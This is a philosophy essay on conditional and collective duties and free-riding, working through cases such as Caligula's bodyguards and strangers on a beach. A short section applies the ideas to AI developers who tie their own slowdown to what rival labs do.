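# Conditional duties to act on safety, and how they invite free-riding

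## Group duties, conditional duties and free-riding

A conditional duty is a duty to act if some condition holds. Duties about safety often seem to take this form, because many safety measures work only when several parties take them together, and each party can say that it will act if the others do. Philosophers have mostly studied the problem through examples of small rescues. Schwenkenbecher (2019), in *Collective Moral Obligations*, describes two hikers who find a third trapped under a fallen tree, with nobody else around to help. The two can lift the tree only by working together, and the third hiker will probably die unless they do.

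Suppose one hiker goes up to the tree and the other just stands on the path. If people only have duties to do what they can, the willing hiker can hardly have a duty to lift the tree, since straining at it alone would free nobody. But it would be strange if she were free to walk on. She should at least find out whether she really is too weak to shift it, because a life depends on the answer. Schwenkenbecher thinks most people would also expect her to try to persuade the idle hiker, because his unwillingness is something she might change, unlike the weight of the tree, and would expect each hiker to show willingness without waiting for the other.

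### Duties of groups and duties of members

If the two hikers together have a duty to free the third, that duty is a *collective obligation*, meaning it falls on the group as a group. Neither hiker can have the same duty individually, because neither can free anyone alone. *Distributing Collective Obligation* (Aas 2015) uses the term *member obligation* for what one member must do, or be disposed to do, because the group has its duty. Much of the philosophical dispute is about what member obligations require.

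Schwenkenbecher finds two faults in treating the hikers' duty as a *conditional obligation*, under which each must lift if the other lifts. The hikers can deadlock, each waiting for the other to start. They can also release each other from the duty, because if neither lifts, the condition is false for both. The third hiker then dies without anyone having broken a duty or done wrong.

Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, replaces the "if" in the condition with "unless". Her example is a firm of four furniture removers who drop a piano on a child and can lift it off only if all four take part of the weight. On her account, each man must do his share unless he reasonably believes that at least one of the others will not. If his duty were to lift only if he believed the others would, he could escape it by never forming that belief. With "unless", uncertainty does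 not excuse him, because he must lift unless he has good grounds to expect a default. When three of the men have bent down and are waiting for the fourth, he does not get out of lifting by stubbornly refusing to believe that they mean it.

In one of Schwenkenbecher's variants, two people sit in separate rooms, each with a red button, and cannot communicate. If both press, somebody trapped under a log elsewhere escapes; if neither does, that person will most likely die. Schwenkenbecher hopes most people will agree that each must press, although neither knows what the other will do. Lawford-Smith's wording also implies that each must press, since neither has any reason to expect the other to refuse.

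Her wording has a less comfortable result when the members collude. Suppose the removers agree that none of them will lift. Each then has excellent evidence that the others won't, so none has a duty to lift. Lawford-Smith accepts this. She thinks the men are to blame for conspiring, but not for failing to heave at a piano that none of them could move alone. Other philosophers believe she overlooks whether the members are willing to act. Goodin argues in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* that the unwillingness of others excuses only someone who was genuinely willing, and Aas includes a similar idea in his account of member obligation. From here on, *readiness* means being prepared to do one's part on becoming sufficiently certain that enough others will do theirs, so a hiker who is not yet certain of the others can be ready and still be right not to lift.

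### Free-riding and public goods

*Free-riding* is benefiting from what others contribute to a shared good without contributing oneself. The standard cases concern *public goods*. Definitions vary, but most require that nobody can be kept from enjoying the good except at excessive cost, that one person's enjoyment leaves no less for anyone else, or both. The usual examples, all found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, are street lighting, lighthouses, national defence and clean air. Safety is often a public good too. A levee that keeps a town dry also protects the house of a resident who paid nothing towards it. Restraint can also be a contribution. A factory contributes to clean air by limiting its own smoke, and a company that slowed down a risky line of research would be contributing in the same way.

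A resident may be tempted to free-ride on a town levee because she reasons that if enough neighbours pay, it will be built without her, and if too few pay, her money won't make the difference. Either way, she does better to keep the money. If the whole town reasons like this, no levee is built. Strictly speaking, nobody has then taken a free ride, because nobody has provided anything for the others to benefit from. A group can therefore end up with no protection because its members all wait for one another, even though none of them is free-riding.

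Some people do not contribute because they dislike being the "sucker" whose effort others free-ride on. This dislike can stop them even when contributing would leave them better off. An outsider who sees only that someone has not paid, or has offered to pay once the others have, cannot tell whether the motive is greed or distrust.

David Hume observed in the 1730s that free-riding depends on the size of the group. Two neighbours who own a meadow in common will manage to drain it, he wrote, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand neighbours will not, because each looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest. Like the hikers, the two neighbours can't free-ride, because if either holds back, the meadow won't be drained and neither will benefit.

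### Three kinds of joint action

Hume's contrast involves both the number of people and how the result depends on each person's contribution. Lawford-Smith's classification, with the names slightly changed, is useful for describing that dependence.

*Strictly joint* action achieves its aim only if everyone takes part, so a single refusal makes the others' contributions pointless. Lifting the tree is strictly joint, and so is lifting the piano when it takes all four men. Keeping a dangerous secret is another example. If three laboratories know how to make a virus more contagious, the method stays secret only while all three keep quiet.

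A *threshold* action achieves its aim if enough people take part. In August 2014 a man became stuck between a commuter train and the platform at a station in Perth, Australia, and dozens of people on the platform pushed together until the carriage tilted and he could get free. More people were present than were needed. A push can be pointless because too few others are pushing or because enough already are. If tilting the carriage takes *k* people, one more push changes the outcome only when exactly *k* − 1 others are pushing.

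Schwenkenbecher observes that every commuter on the platform can reason this way, conclude that her own push is unlikely to be decisive, and stay where she is. She may be right, but how good an excuse that is depends on how many people are needed and how likely the others are to push. Suppose there are 50 people on the platform and 25 of them must push. If each of the other 49 is as likely as not to join in, independently of the rest, the chance that one particular person's push is decisive is about 11 per cent, which is high when pushing takes a minute's effort and could save a life. If each of the others joins in with a probability of 80 per cent, the chance drops to about one in a million, but then the man is almost certain to get free anyway. Schwenkenbecher's own answer is that the commuters should start from what they can do together and work back to what each must do, without asking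 at every step whether a single push would be decisive.

Lawford-Smith's rule for threshold cases is that a member must do her share unless she reasonably believes that enough others will do theirs to finish the job. Taken literally, the rule requires a commuter to push even when she knows that nobody will join her. This is in tension with Lawford-Smith's piano case, in which a man is excused from lifting if he knows that the others will run away. The natural repair is to excuse a member both when enough others will act and when far too few will. Lawford-Smith also describes a version in which extra helpers get in each other's way, so a latecomer does best to stay out.

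*Divisible* action achieves its aim in proportion to how many people take part. If ten factories discharge poison into a river and one of them installs a filter, the water downstream becomes somewhat safer, whatever the other nine do. Lawford-Smith imagines a piano that hurts the child a little less with every extra person who pushes at it. Each member then has a duty to do a share regardless of what she expects from the others, and stronger people have larger shares. Edmundson (2015), in *Distributive Justice and Distributed Obligations*, agrees that the duty to contribute a share is unconditional when each share goes part of the way towards what the group owes. A factory owner therefore has little excuse for waiting until the others install filters.

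Much therefore depends on which kind of action a safety measure is, and the parties often get to describe it. In the river case, filtering is divisible if the aim is to reduce the poison in the water. But if the aim is to make the water fit to drink, and that takes eight filters, filtering is a threshold action, and the owner of the only filter can complain that it has achieved nothing. An owner who doesn't want to buy a filter has an obvious reason to prefer the second description, though he may also be right if water just short of drinkable is no use to anyone.

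### Three answers

Aas defends the *readiness view*, which holds that every member of a group with a collective obligation must be ready to do a part if enough others will do theirs. If the others won't act, that can excuse her from acting, but not from being ready. Being ready includes being willing to help with the signalling and organising that the action needs. Strangers can share such an obligation, provided that their readiness would make it likely enough that they act.

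On the *assurance view*, the difficulty is that members don't know whether the others will cooperate. If each member already does best by cooperating when the rest do, a further duty to be ready adds little, and the members instead need good evidence that the others will cooperate. For the hikers, a shout across the path might be enough evidence.

On the *sceptical view*, a group with no organisation owes nothing, because it is not an agent. Lawford-Smith holds this view. On her account, her removers can have a collective obligation because they are a firm, but a chance collection of passers-by cannot, because "non-existent agents cannot have obligations". The passers-by may still have individual duties, such as trying to form a group that could lift the piano.

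### Why the question is pressing for AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time, have begun to describe their own restraint as conditional on what others do. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 of their employees wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it expects that it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Whether that is a fair excuse depends on what kind of action slowing down is. Anthropic says a pause by one lab "accomplishes much less" than a joint one, which is weaker than saying it accomplishes nothing, so by its own account pausing is not strictly joint. But Anthropic also warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely lets the least cautious developers catch up.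 If that is right, restraint by a few could do harm until enough others join, and none of the three kinds of action quite fits. Other measures look much closer to divisible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic, which he heads, to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman of OpenAI has also said that labs should first do what they can on their own, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

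## Caligula's bodyguards: the duty to be ready to act

Aas reaches the readiness view by finding counterexamples to simpler accounts of member obligation. He begins with a small towing company. The owner has to provide a working truck and a lot for the cars, the dispatcher has to take the call, and the driver has to hitch up the car and pull it to the lot. If the company has agreed to tow a car, it has a duty to do so, and Aas asks what duties the three people then have.

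### The tow-truck company

The simplest answer is that each must do his part, but then the driver would have a duty to hitch up a car even when he knows that the owner hasn't provided a lot and he has nowhere to take it. The philosopher Bill Wringe accepts a mild version of this answer, in which every member always has some duty to do a part, although other considerations may outweigh it. Aas sees no reason to believe in even a weak duty to make efforts that are bound to fail.

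A slightly better answer is that each must do his part if the others do theirs. This excuses the driver when there is no lot, but it also excuses everyone in a company where nobody cares about the work. The dispatcher ignores the phone, the driver stays at home, the owner never rents a lot, and none of them cares enough to find out whether the others would work if he did. None has broken the rule, because in each case the others aren't doing their parts. Aas calls this ridiculous, since the members have excused one another just by being badly motivated.

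He takes the objection from Goodin. Being unwilling to do a duty doesn't excuse anyone from it, so the driver shouldn't be able to get the same excuse indirectly by working with people like himself. Goodin excuses only the genuinely willing, so two drivers can stay home on the same day because they lack the same lot, and only the willing one has an excuse.

Being willing has to mean more here than being disposed to act if the other acts, because two people with that disposition can still deadlock, as the hikers could. Goodin therefore adds a second commitment, which Aas gives as "I will if you will and I will (if you will if I will)". Each person then responds to how the other is disposed as well as to what the other does. In the case of the two hikers and the fallen tree, he will lift if she lifts. That meets the condition in the second half of her commitment, so she lifts, and the same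 reasoning works for him. But each has to know how the other is disposed, and much of the trouble with readiness comes from that.

### Two buttons

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, had already shown with a very artificial example how two people can each act faultlessly while the pair does badly. Whiff and Poof each have a button, and neither can influence what the other does. The value of the result depends on both of them:

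| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither pushes, so the result is worth 6. If Whiff alone had pushed, it would have been worth 0, so Whiff did the best he could given what Poof did. The same is true of Poof. Yet the result is worth 4 less than if both had pushed, when each would also have done the best he could given what the other did. Both outcomes satisfy the rule that each should do the best he can given what the other does, so obeying the rule does not guarantee the better one. Regan was criticizing act-utilitarianism, the theory that each person should always do whatever has the best consequences, but "do your part if the others do" has the same weakness.

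It may seem obvious that both should push, and the philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that rational people of goodwill, who knew the facts and knew this about each other, would do so. Regan agrees that it is in some sense obvious, but denies that act-utilitarianism explains why. If Poof does not push, for whatever reason, then under act-utilitarianism Whiff should not push either. Woodard (2003), in *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, uses the table to explain the difficulty. Someone choosing a response to the other player compares results within a row or a column, but 10 and 6 lie on a diagonal, and comparing them requires asking what the two players could do together.

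In Regan's own theory, each person begins by holding himself ready to co-operate with anyone else who is willing and able. He then works out who those people are and what everyone else will do, identifies the co-operators' best plan given what the others will do, and does his part in it. If nobody else will co-operate, he does the best he can alone. Regan quotes the philosopher Colin Strang on a lifeboat that needs two people to launch and crew it. The least a lone volunteer can do, and sometimes the most, is to "offer and hold himself ready".

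### Wide and narrow scope

Under Lawford-Smith's rule, a member must do her share unless she reasonably believes that the others will not do theirs. This is a more serious attempt to stop people from excusing each other from acting. The rule has two readings, which differ in the scope of "must", or how much of the sentence the word governs.

Kewa is one of her four furniture removers, and the other three have run away from the piano. On the narrow-scope reading, Kewa has a duty to lift unless he reasonably believes that the others won't, so when he sees them run, the duty dissolves. On the wide-scope reading, which Lawford-Smith adopts, he has a duty to do one of two things: lift, or reasonably believe that the others won't. He still has that duty after they run, and he fulfils it by having the belief. If O means "it is obligatory that", L is lifting and B is having the reasonable belief,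 the two readings are:

- Narrow: if not B, then O(L)
- Wide: O(L or B)

On both readings, Kewa is at fault only when he neither lifts nor has the belief. Aas still thinks the choice between them matters, because on the narrow reading a member who needn't act has no duty at all, which makes it hard to say what the indifferent tow-truck crew did wrong. On the wide reading, anyone who doesn't act has to meet another requirement instead. Aas keeps the wide reading's structure but disagrees with Lawford-Smith about what should come after the "or".

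On her account, all the removers can fulfil their duties without anyone lifting the piano to free the child. She admits that this looks strange, since a cake cut into eight should be gone once eight people have each eaten their slice. But only unconditional duties would guarantee that the piano is lifted if everyone fulfilled them, and they would require Kewa to keep pushing at it alone when he could be looking for help.

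The idle tow-truck crew break her rule, because none of them has checked on the others and so none has good grounds for believing that the others won't work. But the driver doesn't break it if he happens to hear that there is no lot, even if the news delights him and he would have stayed at home anyway.

### The two versions of the bodyguard case

Members of the imperial guard killed the Roman emperor Caligula in AD 41. Aas imagines guards in a harder position. Only they can remove Caligula, they can do it only by killing him, and no guard can do it alone. Surveillance prevents them from planning together. If they all try, they will succeed without much risk, but if one guard starts and the rest hang back, the consequences for him will be horrible. Each guard is revolted by what Caligula does and supposes that the others, as decent Romans, are too and may be willing to join in. But he can't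 be confident either way about whether they would back him if he started.

Under Lawford-Smith's rule, each guard must attack, because he has no good grounds for believing that the others will fail him. The two people in separate rooms must also press their red buttons without knowing what the other will do, but they lose little if a press is wasted. Aas finds it implausible that any guard has a duty to risk so much on such uncertain support. Yet he thinks the bodyguard as a whole ought to kill Caligula, because killing him is tremendously important and nobody else can do it. If both judgements are right, a group can have a duty even though none of its members has the duty that Lawford-Smith describes. Her condition for excusing a guard is then too strict, because he is excused if he isn't confident that the others will join him, even if he has no good grounds for believing that they won't.

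Lawford-Smith thinks a group can do something only if its members can each do their parts, and she treats a step as unavailable to someone if taking it would be wildly reckless. She could therefore reply that no guard can begin, so the bodyguard as a group cannot kill Caligula and has no duty to. The case counts against her view only if Aas is right to judge the group's ability by what would happen if all the guards tried together.

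In the other version of the case, the guards have the same beliefs and the same good grounds for them, but they are mistaken about each other, because enough of them are less decent than they look and would falter once an attempt began. One guard would act as soon as he was sure enough of the rest, and another never would. Both are reasonably uncertain, and neither acts. Aas holds that the ready guard has met all his obligations and that the unready guard has not. If he is right, no change to the belief condition will fix the rule, because the two guards act alike and believe the same things about the others but differ in what they would do if they became more certain.

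Someone might object that the unready guard has a bad character but hasn't failed in any duty. Pinkert (2015), in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, defends a requirement much like readiness and describes it as a matter of virtue. In his example, Ann and Ben own factories on opposite banks of a river, each employing 100 people, and another 100 people live by fishing downstream. The waste from either factory is enough to kill all the fish. If only one owner switches to clean production, the other undercuts the clean factory and drives it out of business. 300 livelihoods survive if both are clean, 200 if both pollute, and 100 if only one is clean. Ann and Ben both pollute, and each would carry on even if the other stopped, so neither could have improved matters. Pinkert faults them for what they would have done, because he thinks people ought to be such that they would act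 well if others acted differently.

Even if we call this readiness a virtue, it affects what others ought to do. If Ann would go clean once Ben did, Ben could save the fishing community by going first. He would then have no excuse for polluting, and would act wrongly if he did.

### The Complex and Simple Obligations

After the two bodyguard cases, Aas states what he calls the Complex Obligation. Whenever a group has a duty to do something, each member must either

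- do her part, or
- be sufficiently and reasonably uncertain that the others will act, and also be prepared to act on becoming sufficiently and reasonably certain that they will.

The Simple Obligation keeps only the last clause, so all it asks of a member is readiness. In Aas's shorthand, where PREP links a condition to an act and the sign ~ means "not", the two are:

- Complex: O[PART or (UNCERTAIN and PREP(~UNCERTAIN, PART))]
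- Simple: O[PREP(~UNCERTAIN, PART)]

How certain a member must be that others will follow depends on the case, especially on what she knows, or should know, about what will happen if she starts and nobody joins her. A guard can therefore ask for more assurance than a hiker.

An obligation to do either A or both B and C doesn't normally amount to an obligation to do C, but Aas argues that here it very nearly does. Suppose a guard satisfies the Simple Obligation but breaks the Complex one. He isn't doing his part, because that would satisfy the Complex Obligation. He is prepared to act once he is certain that the others will, so if he were uncertain, he would satisfy its second half. He must therefore be certain, and he still doesn't act, even though he is prepared to act once certain.

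If being prepared means that one will act when the condition comes true, a prepared guard who is certain can't fail to act. But Aas thinks this sense of "prepared" is too strong to appear in a duty. A soldier may be prepared to fire on command and then find that his gun has jammed, and he can't have a duty to guarantee something beyond his control. In a weaker sense, a prepared person will act if he is able to. A prepared guard who is certain and doesn't act must then be unable to, so he hasn't broken a duty either.

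The argument does not quite work in reverse. A tow-truck driver on strike may refuse to help tow a car but still hand his keys to a substitute, because he is afraid of losing his job or being arrested. If handing over the keys counts as his part, he has satisfied the Complex Obligation without being ready to act. Aas concedes this but thinks it harmless for his purposes, because such cases could only add to the groups that have duties. Still, they suggest that readiness is not always what matters most, since a reluctant driver who gives up his keys is more useful to someone who wants the car gone than a willing driver who is still waiting to be sure of the dispatcher.

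### Waiting for each other

In the first version of the bodyguard case, the guards might all be ready to act but keep waiting for each other because none of them is certain enough. Nobody would then break either obligation, and Caligula would never be killed. This is a problem for Aas, because he also holds that a group has a duty only if its members' readiness would make it likely enough to act. If his guards could all be ready for years without acting, then by his own condition they had no collective duty to kill Caligula, and the case no longer counts against Lawford-Smith's view. Aas needs some way for readiness to turn into certainty, perhaps through a glance or a small first step that a guard could still pass off as an accident.

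Regan ran into the same problem. If Whiff and Poof are both willing to co-operate but each thinks the other isn't, neither pushes his button and they end up with 6. To avoid this, Whiff has to judge whether Poof is willing and well informed, and whether Poof has judged him correctly, which depends in turn on what Poof thinks Whiff thinks, and so on. Regan works out a decision procedure that resolves this in a finite number of steps. People who follow it successfully always identify one another and nobody else, and they need to know only that each of the others will, at the last step, act on the best plan as he sees it. But this is because correct identification counts as part of following the procedure, so two willing people who misjudge each other have not followed it, even if the mistake was nobody's fault. Regan acknowledges that the procedure would be very difficult to apply in most cases,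 and says that his concern is with theory.

The deadlock is easier to break when people can act in turn and know how the others would respond. If Ben knows that Ann would follow him, he has no reason to wait. People who must choose at the same time, without seeing each other, can't respond to each other this way, and Pinkert accepts that such cases limit his proposal.

### Signalling and organising

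Because so much depends on what members know about one another, it matters whether a member who is ready to act must also tell the others. Aas and Lawford-Smith disagree about this in the case of the German army under Hitler. The army had weapons, training and access to him. Lawford-Smith points out that it also had informers everywhere and was fiercely loyal to Hitler, that soldiers had sworn him a personal oath, and that the penalty for treason was probably death. A soldier who looked for allies would soon have confided in an informer. She concludes that no soldier could, in practice, begin to plan a coup, and that the army therefore had no duty to carry one out.

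Aas replies that this depends on what the officers could have done about the mistrust. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that an old code of honour helped to keep them silent by forbidding the lies they would have had to tell the secret police. If they could have given up the code, each could have become willing to act, removed the barriers to showing it, shown it, and then done his part. The army could then have acted, and should have, unless some of these steps were too dangerous or too wrong to ask of anyone. In July 1944 a group of officers found one another and exploded a bomb close to Hitler, and the regime executed many of them when the coup failed. Some officers were evidently able to signal their willingness, but they faced much the same danger that Lawford-Smith describes.

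Aas treats signalling as part of the duty to be ready, not as a further duty. If someone eats in a restaurant that he knows takes only cash, his duty to be willing to pay is a duty to be willing to pay cash. Similarly, if signalling is the only way to take part, a member who won't signal isn't ready to take part. A guard who would gladly join an attack but refuses to exchange a look with the next man isn't ready if joining requires one.

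However, Aas makes this duty conditional too. Each member must be willing to help organise if the others will. The deadlock then returns one stage earlier, when two people are each ready to signal once the other has. Lawford-Smith sees the same regress among strangers who must first form a group, and says it stops only when somebody believes the others will do their shares.

A duty to signal whether or not others do would also stop the free-riding. Collins (2019), in *Beyond individualism*, argues that individuals have duties to signal their willingness to coordinate when they could do more good together than separately. Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, argues that when too few people are willing to contribute to an important outcome, individuals may have a duty to increase the number. This seems right where signalling is safe. A signal can be useful even if nobody has sent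 one before, so there is less excuse for withholding it than for not acting. Strang's volunteer can't launch the lifeboat alone, but he can shout for a second man. For the guards and the German officers, a signal to the wrong person could be fatal, so they have almost as good an excuse for waiting to signal as for waiting to attack.

### Readiness and pretence

A guard loses nothing today by intending to attack Caligula on the day that everybody else does. Aas warns against making conditional intentions "too cheap", but by this he means that someone's moral reason to form such an intention depends on whether she would have strong enough reason to carry it out once the condition came true. If joining in meant certain death even with everyone's help, a guard might have no duty to be ready. This restricts when a philosopher can say that people have a duty to be ready, but people who have the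 duty can still claim just as freely to have fulfilled it.

An insincere guard has several possible excuses. He can say that he isn't certain enough yet. Aas requires the uncertainty to be reasonable, which rules out a guard who wants a guarantee from every colleague before he moves. Hindriks adds that the importance of the outcome matters. After an hour searching a shopping mall, people may give up on a lost teddy bear but not on a lost child, even if the chance of success is the same. Still, honest people can disagree about how much certainty a case calls for, and a pretender can use that disagreement as an excuse. When the moment comes, he can also say that he was unable to act, since readiness in Aas's weaker sense covers only what a person is able to do. And if plenty of others are acting, he can say that they don't need him. Aas is unsure whether the chance of surplus help should affect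 what a member owes, or whether it is one more way for people to excuse each other.

An observer has little evidence of whether someone is ready to act. In the second version of the bodyguard case, even the other guards, who know these men well, have misjudged them. The question can be settled only once the condition is met, and sometimes not even then. Before that, the best evidence is probably what a person does to prepare. A tow-truck driver who is ready to work keeps fuel in the truck and calls the owner to ask about the lot, while an idle driver would rather not ask because the answer might oblige him to work. But a lack of visible preparation proves little when preparing is dangerous, since a guard who means to kill the emperor has good reason to look loyal.

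This allows a first kind of free-riding, in which a guard claims a readiness that is never tested. Suppose there are ten guards and it takes seven to kill Caligula. One says he would join if the others did, but has no intention of doing so. If seven others act, he is rid of Caligula without taking any risk, and he can say it was over before he could be sure the others were acting. If nobody acts, he keeps his reputation as an honourable man. The worst outcome is that six guards believe him, attack expecting him to be the seventh, and die.

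Woodard holds a more demanding view that would partly rule out this way of avoiding the duty. Most philosophers who think that a good group action gives each member a reason to play her part say she has that reason only if enough of the others are willing to play theirs. Woodard drops this requirement. In an example he takes from Bernard Williams, George, a chemist, needs to support his family and can only get a job developing chemical weapons. If he refuses, somebody equally capable will take the job. Woodard thinks George still has a reason to refuse, because refusing is his part in stopping this research altogether, which the chemists could do together. On this view, George can't excuse himself by saying that he would gladly refuse if the others did.

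On this view, the unwillingness of others usually weakens a reason without removing it, and the likely consequences of acting alone can outweigh the weakened reason. Woodard admits that people would then have reasons to play their parts in a great many things that groups could do but won't. He is undecided whether to accept that or to restrict such reasons to cases where the others have no reasonable grounds for being unwilling. The view puts most pressure on people like George, whose refusal would be bad for him but would harm few others. It puts much less on a guard, because a lone attack on Caligula would fail and bring terrible consequences for the attacker. Readiness is about all that anyone can ask of the guard, and one who only pretends to be ready is as hard to catch as before.

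## Strangers on a beach: can an unorganised group have a duty?

Caligula's guards couldn't plan together, but they served in one corps under the same orders, so it is natural to think of them as a group. People sunbathing on the same beach have much less in common. In *Collectives' duties and collectivization duties* (2013), Collins imagined a swimmer drowning too far out for any beachgoer to reach alone. The beachgoers could save her by forming a human chain. Suppose nobody organises one, and she drowns.

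It seems obvious that somebody has done wrong, but it is hard to say who. No single beachgoer could have saved the swimmer. The beachgoers could have done it together, but they are just people who happened to come to the beach that day.

### Held's subway car

In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held argued that strangers can be responsible as a group. She imagined seven strangers in a subway car. One of them pushes another to the floor, then beats and strangles him to death over five minutes while the other five watch. Held supposes that two or more of the five could almost certainly have subdued the attacker without serious injury. Any reasonable person would have wanted to stop him, and it was clear enough what to do, so she holds the five responsible for failing to act as a group.

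In other emergencies the right course is less clear, and strangers may not settle on a plan in time. Held thinks that each of them may be responsible for not helping to turn the crowd into an organised group, even though none is responsible for the lack of a rescue. The human chain falls in between, because everyone can see that the swimmer needs help, but somebody has to think of a chain and get people to link arms.

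Held also thinks that if a random collection of people is responsible for a failure, every member is responsible for it, though perhaps to different degrees. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, finds this hard to accept. In his version of the case, the attacker is stronger than any one passenger, and he asks what each passenger is responsible for not doing. It can't be subduing the attacker, which none of them could have done alone, or stepping in alone, because morality doesn't require anyone to take that risk. It might be gathering a group, but the failure in the car seems to be that nobody stopped the beating.

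Schmid then adds a passenger who does everything she can. She calls the police and asks the others to help her stop it, but they won't meet her eye. The group she belongs to still fails to act, but she has done nothing wrong. So if the group is to blame, that doesn't automatically make every member blameworthy. Schmid argues that strangers can fail as a group when they are aware of the emergency together, as something that *we* ought to deal with. On this view, the whole group has failed, but the people who refused to help are to blame.

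### Only agents have duties

Collins shares the sceptical view that only agents can have duties, so she denies that the beachgoers, as a group, have any duty to begin with. She calls groups with enough structure to be agents *collectives*. According to Björnsson's *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, Collins holds in her later book that a collective must have a procedure by which the group as a whole makes decisions. A company has one, and so do a few friends who talk over which way to snowboard down a mountain until they agree. The beachgoers have no such procedure, but each of them has a *collectivisation duty*, a duty to take steps towards forming a collective. Once formed, the collective has a duty to save the swimmer and can assign tasks to its members.

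The later book also allows for a rescue without a new collective. According to the review of *Group Duties* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book's "Coordination Principle" applies when no other group is better able to help. Each person must then respond to what the others do, aiming either at the rescue itself or at forming a collective. For example, someone who sees three people linking arms can take the next hand. Collins treats "they ought to save her" as shorthand for each person's duties. Björnsson thinks her defence of this reinterpretation fails, as does her defence of the claim that a group needs a decision procedure to have duties.

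In 2015 Lawford-Smith argued that assigning duties to uncoordinated groups is both mistaken and unhelpful. Suppose it takes three people to push a stalled car, but the two friends with you refuse to help because they can't stand the driver. Being told that "we" have a duty to start the car doesn't help you decide what to do.

Lawford-Smith proposes two remedies. One is for people to become more responsive to one another, so that they notice when a job needs several people and fit in with what others are already doing. The other is to set up organised groups in advance, as a seaside town does when it starts a lifeguard service. She thinks organised groups are slightly more reliable, because strangers won't always know which jobs need doing or who should do them.

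Responsive strangers might well form a human chain without anyone giving orders, which seems to help Held's case. Lawford-Smith considers replying that such people are organised by shared norms instead of a leader, and so count as a collective. She is more confident of a simpler reply, that responsiveness is a property of individuals, so we can describe everything each person should do without also giving the group a duty.

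She accepts that, on this view, if the beachgoers failed only in their individual duties to signal and organise, we can regret the swimmer's death but can't strictly call it avoidable, because no agent had it under control. That is hard to believe, since ten people could have prevented the death by holding hands. Another objection, that failing to organise is too small a wrong to account for the death, is easier to answer. Calling an ambulance is also a small act, but someone who can't be bothered to do it for a dying person does something terrible.

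### A duty that people have together

Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, agrees with Collins that only agents can have duties, but thinks strangers can have a duty jointly. Her example is a car crash with five witnesses. Two of them keep other cars away, one calls the police and an ambulance, and two pull the driver out and give first aid. None of them could have saved him alone. They didn't form a new agent, since they had no rules for making decisions and their group was temporary. Schwenkenbecher compares them to two people dancing. Describing each dancer's movements separately leaves something out, even though the couple isn't a third dancer, and if the two had a duty to dance, they would have it together.

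She therefore thinks Held was imprecise in saying that the group had a duty. The passengers in the subway car are at fault as individuals, each for failing in a duty shared with the others. This makes their wrong a failure to help the victim, as Schmid wanted, while keeping the principle that only agents have duties. But a duty that several people have together and none has alone looks a lot like a duty of the group. Aas thinks it is "a very short step" from accepting that unorganised groups can act to accepting that they are agents.

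### Whether a crowd can try

Aas points out that an agent is just something that can act. Collins reasons that the beachgoers cannot act because they are not an agent, but one can also reason that if they can act, they are an agent.

Many philosophers think that being able to do something means, roughly, that one would be likely to do it if one tried. So Aas needs to show that a crowd can try. He supposes that each beachgoer intends to help if the others will, and that they talk frantically about how to reach the swimmer but don't find a way in time. It seems right to say that they tried to save her. But no individual tried to save her, because each knew that she was too far out to reach alone. Each tried to *help* save her, which is different, just as someone who encourages a friend to train for a race isn't trying to win it. Aas concludes that the group tried to save her. If the same sort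 of effort had succeeded, the group would have saved her by trying to, so it would have been able to act.

This argument relies heavily on an ordinary phrase, and Aas admits that people who use it may be confused. He thinks we should take them at their word unless the idea of a group trying is mysterious, and he doesn't think it is. A group's trying may consist only of each member's intention to act if the others do. Lawford-Smith could accept that every member had this intention and still say that only the individuals tried. She and Aas would then agree about everything that happened on the beach but disagree about whether the crowd counts as an agent.

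Aas goes on to propose a test, which he calls a conjecture. A group has a duty to do something if and only if

- (a) its members have a duty to be ready to do their part, and
- (b) if the members were ready, the group would be sufficiently likely to do it.

He turns this into three questions:

- **Member ability:** can enough of the members form the intentions they would need in order to be ready?
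- **Member reasons:** given their other reasons and duties, do enough of them have sufficient reason to form those intentions and keep them?
- **Collective ability:** if enough of them formed those intentions, would the group be likely enough to act?

On an ordinary beach, the answer to all three questions is yes. People can intend to join a chain if others will, they have good reason to when a life is at stake and the danger is small, and a few shouts would probably get the chain started. The group therefore has a duty to save the swimmer even before anyone organises it. Aas includes in the group everyone whose willingness to help might affect whether help comes. That could include a strong swimmer in the beach café, but not someone who couldn't arrive in time.

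The answer to the first question is no if too few of the beachgoers can swim, because nobody can have a duty to be ready to do something impossible. The answer to the second may be no if there are sharks in the water, because the beachgoers may not have sufficient reason to be ready to go in. The answer to the third may be no if they have no common language, because they could all be ready and still fail to rescue anyone. Aas thinks nobody would then be to blame for the death, although anyone who didn't care enough to be ready would still be at fault for that.

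Whether these excuses hold depends on how people could help. A human chain needs strong swimmers at the far end, but other people can stand in the shallows and hold on, and a poor swimmer can call the emergency services. Strangers who can't speak to each other can still point at the swimmer and hold out a hand. Aas has in mind a rescue that needs sophisticated coordination, so the beachgoers should look for a simpler way to help before they conclude that they can't.

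For larger groups, the third question is the hardest. Schwenkenbecher argues that humanity as a whole cannot share a duty to end poverty, because people have too little opportunity to act together. Aas is more open to such duties, since he asks whether people could become organised enough, not whether they already are. Kahn (2023) instead gives individuals duties to collectivise, extending Collins's approach to harms from many people's uncoordinated actions.

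Several recent replies appear in a collection by Campbell and Torpman (2024), *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*. In one of them, Vuko Andrić asks why each member should be ready. If the answer is that the group has a duty to save the swimmer, the account is circular, because the group's duty is supposed to depend partly on its members' duties to be ready. Andrić also considers answering that the rescue would be morally important, that it would be the best outcome, or that it would be a duty under certain conditions. None of these answers satisfies him, partly because a group's best action might go beyond what duty requires.

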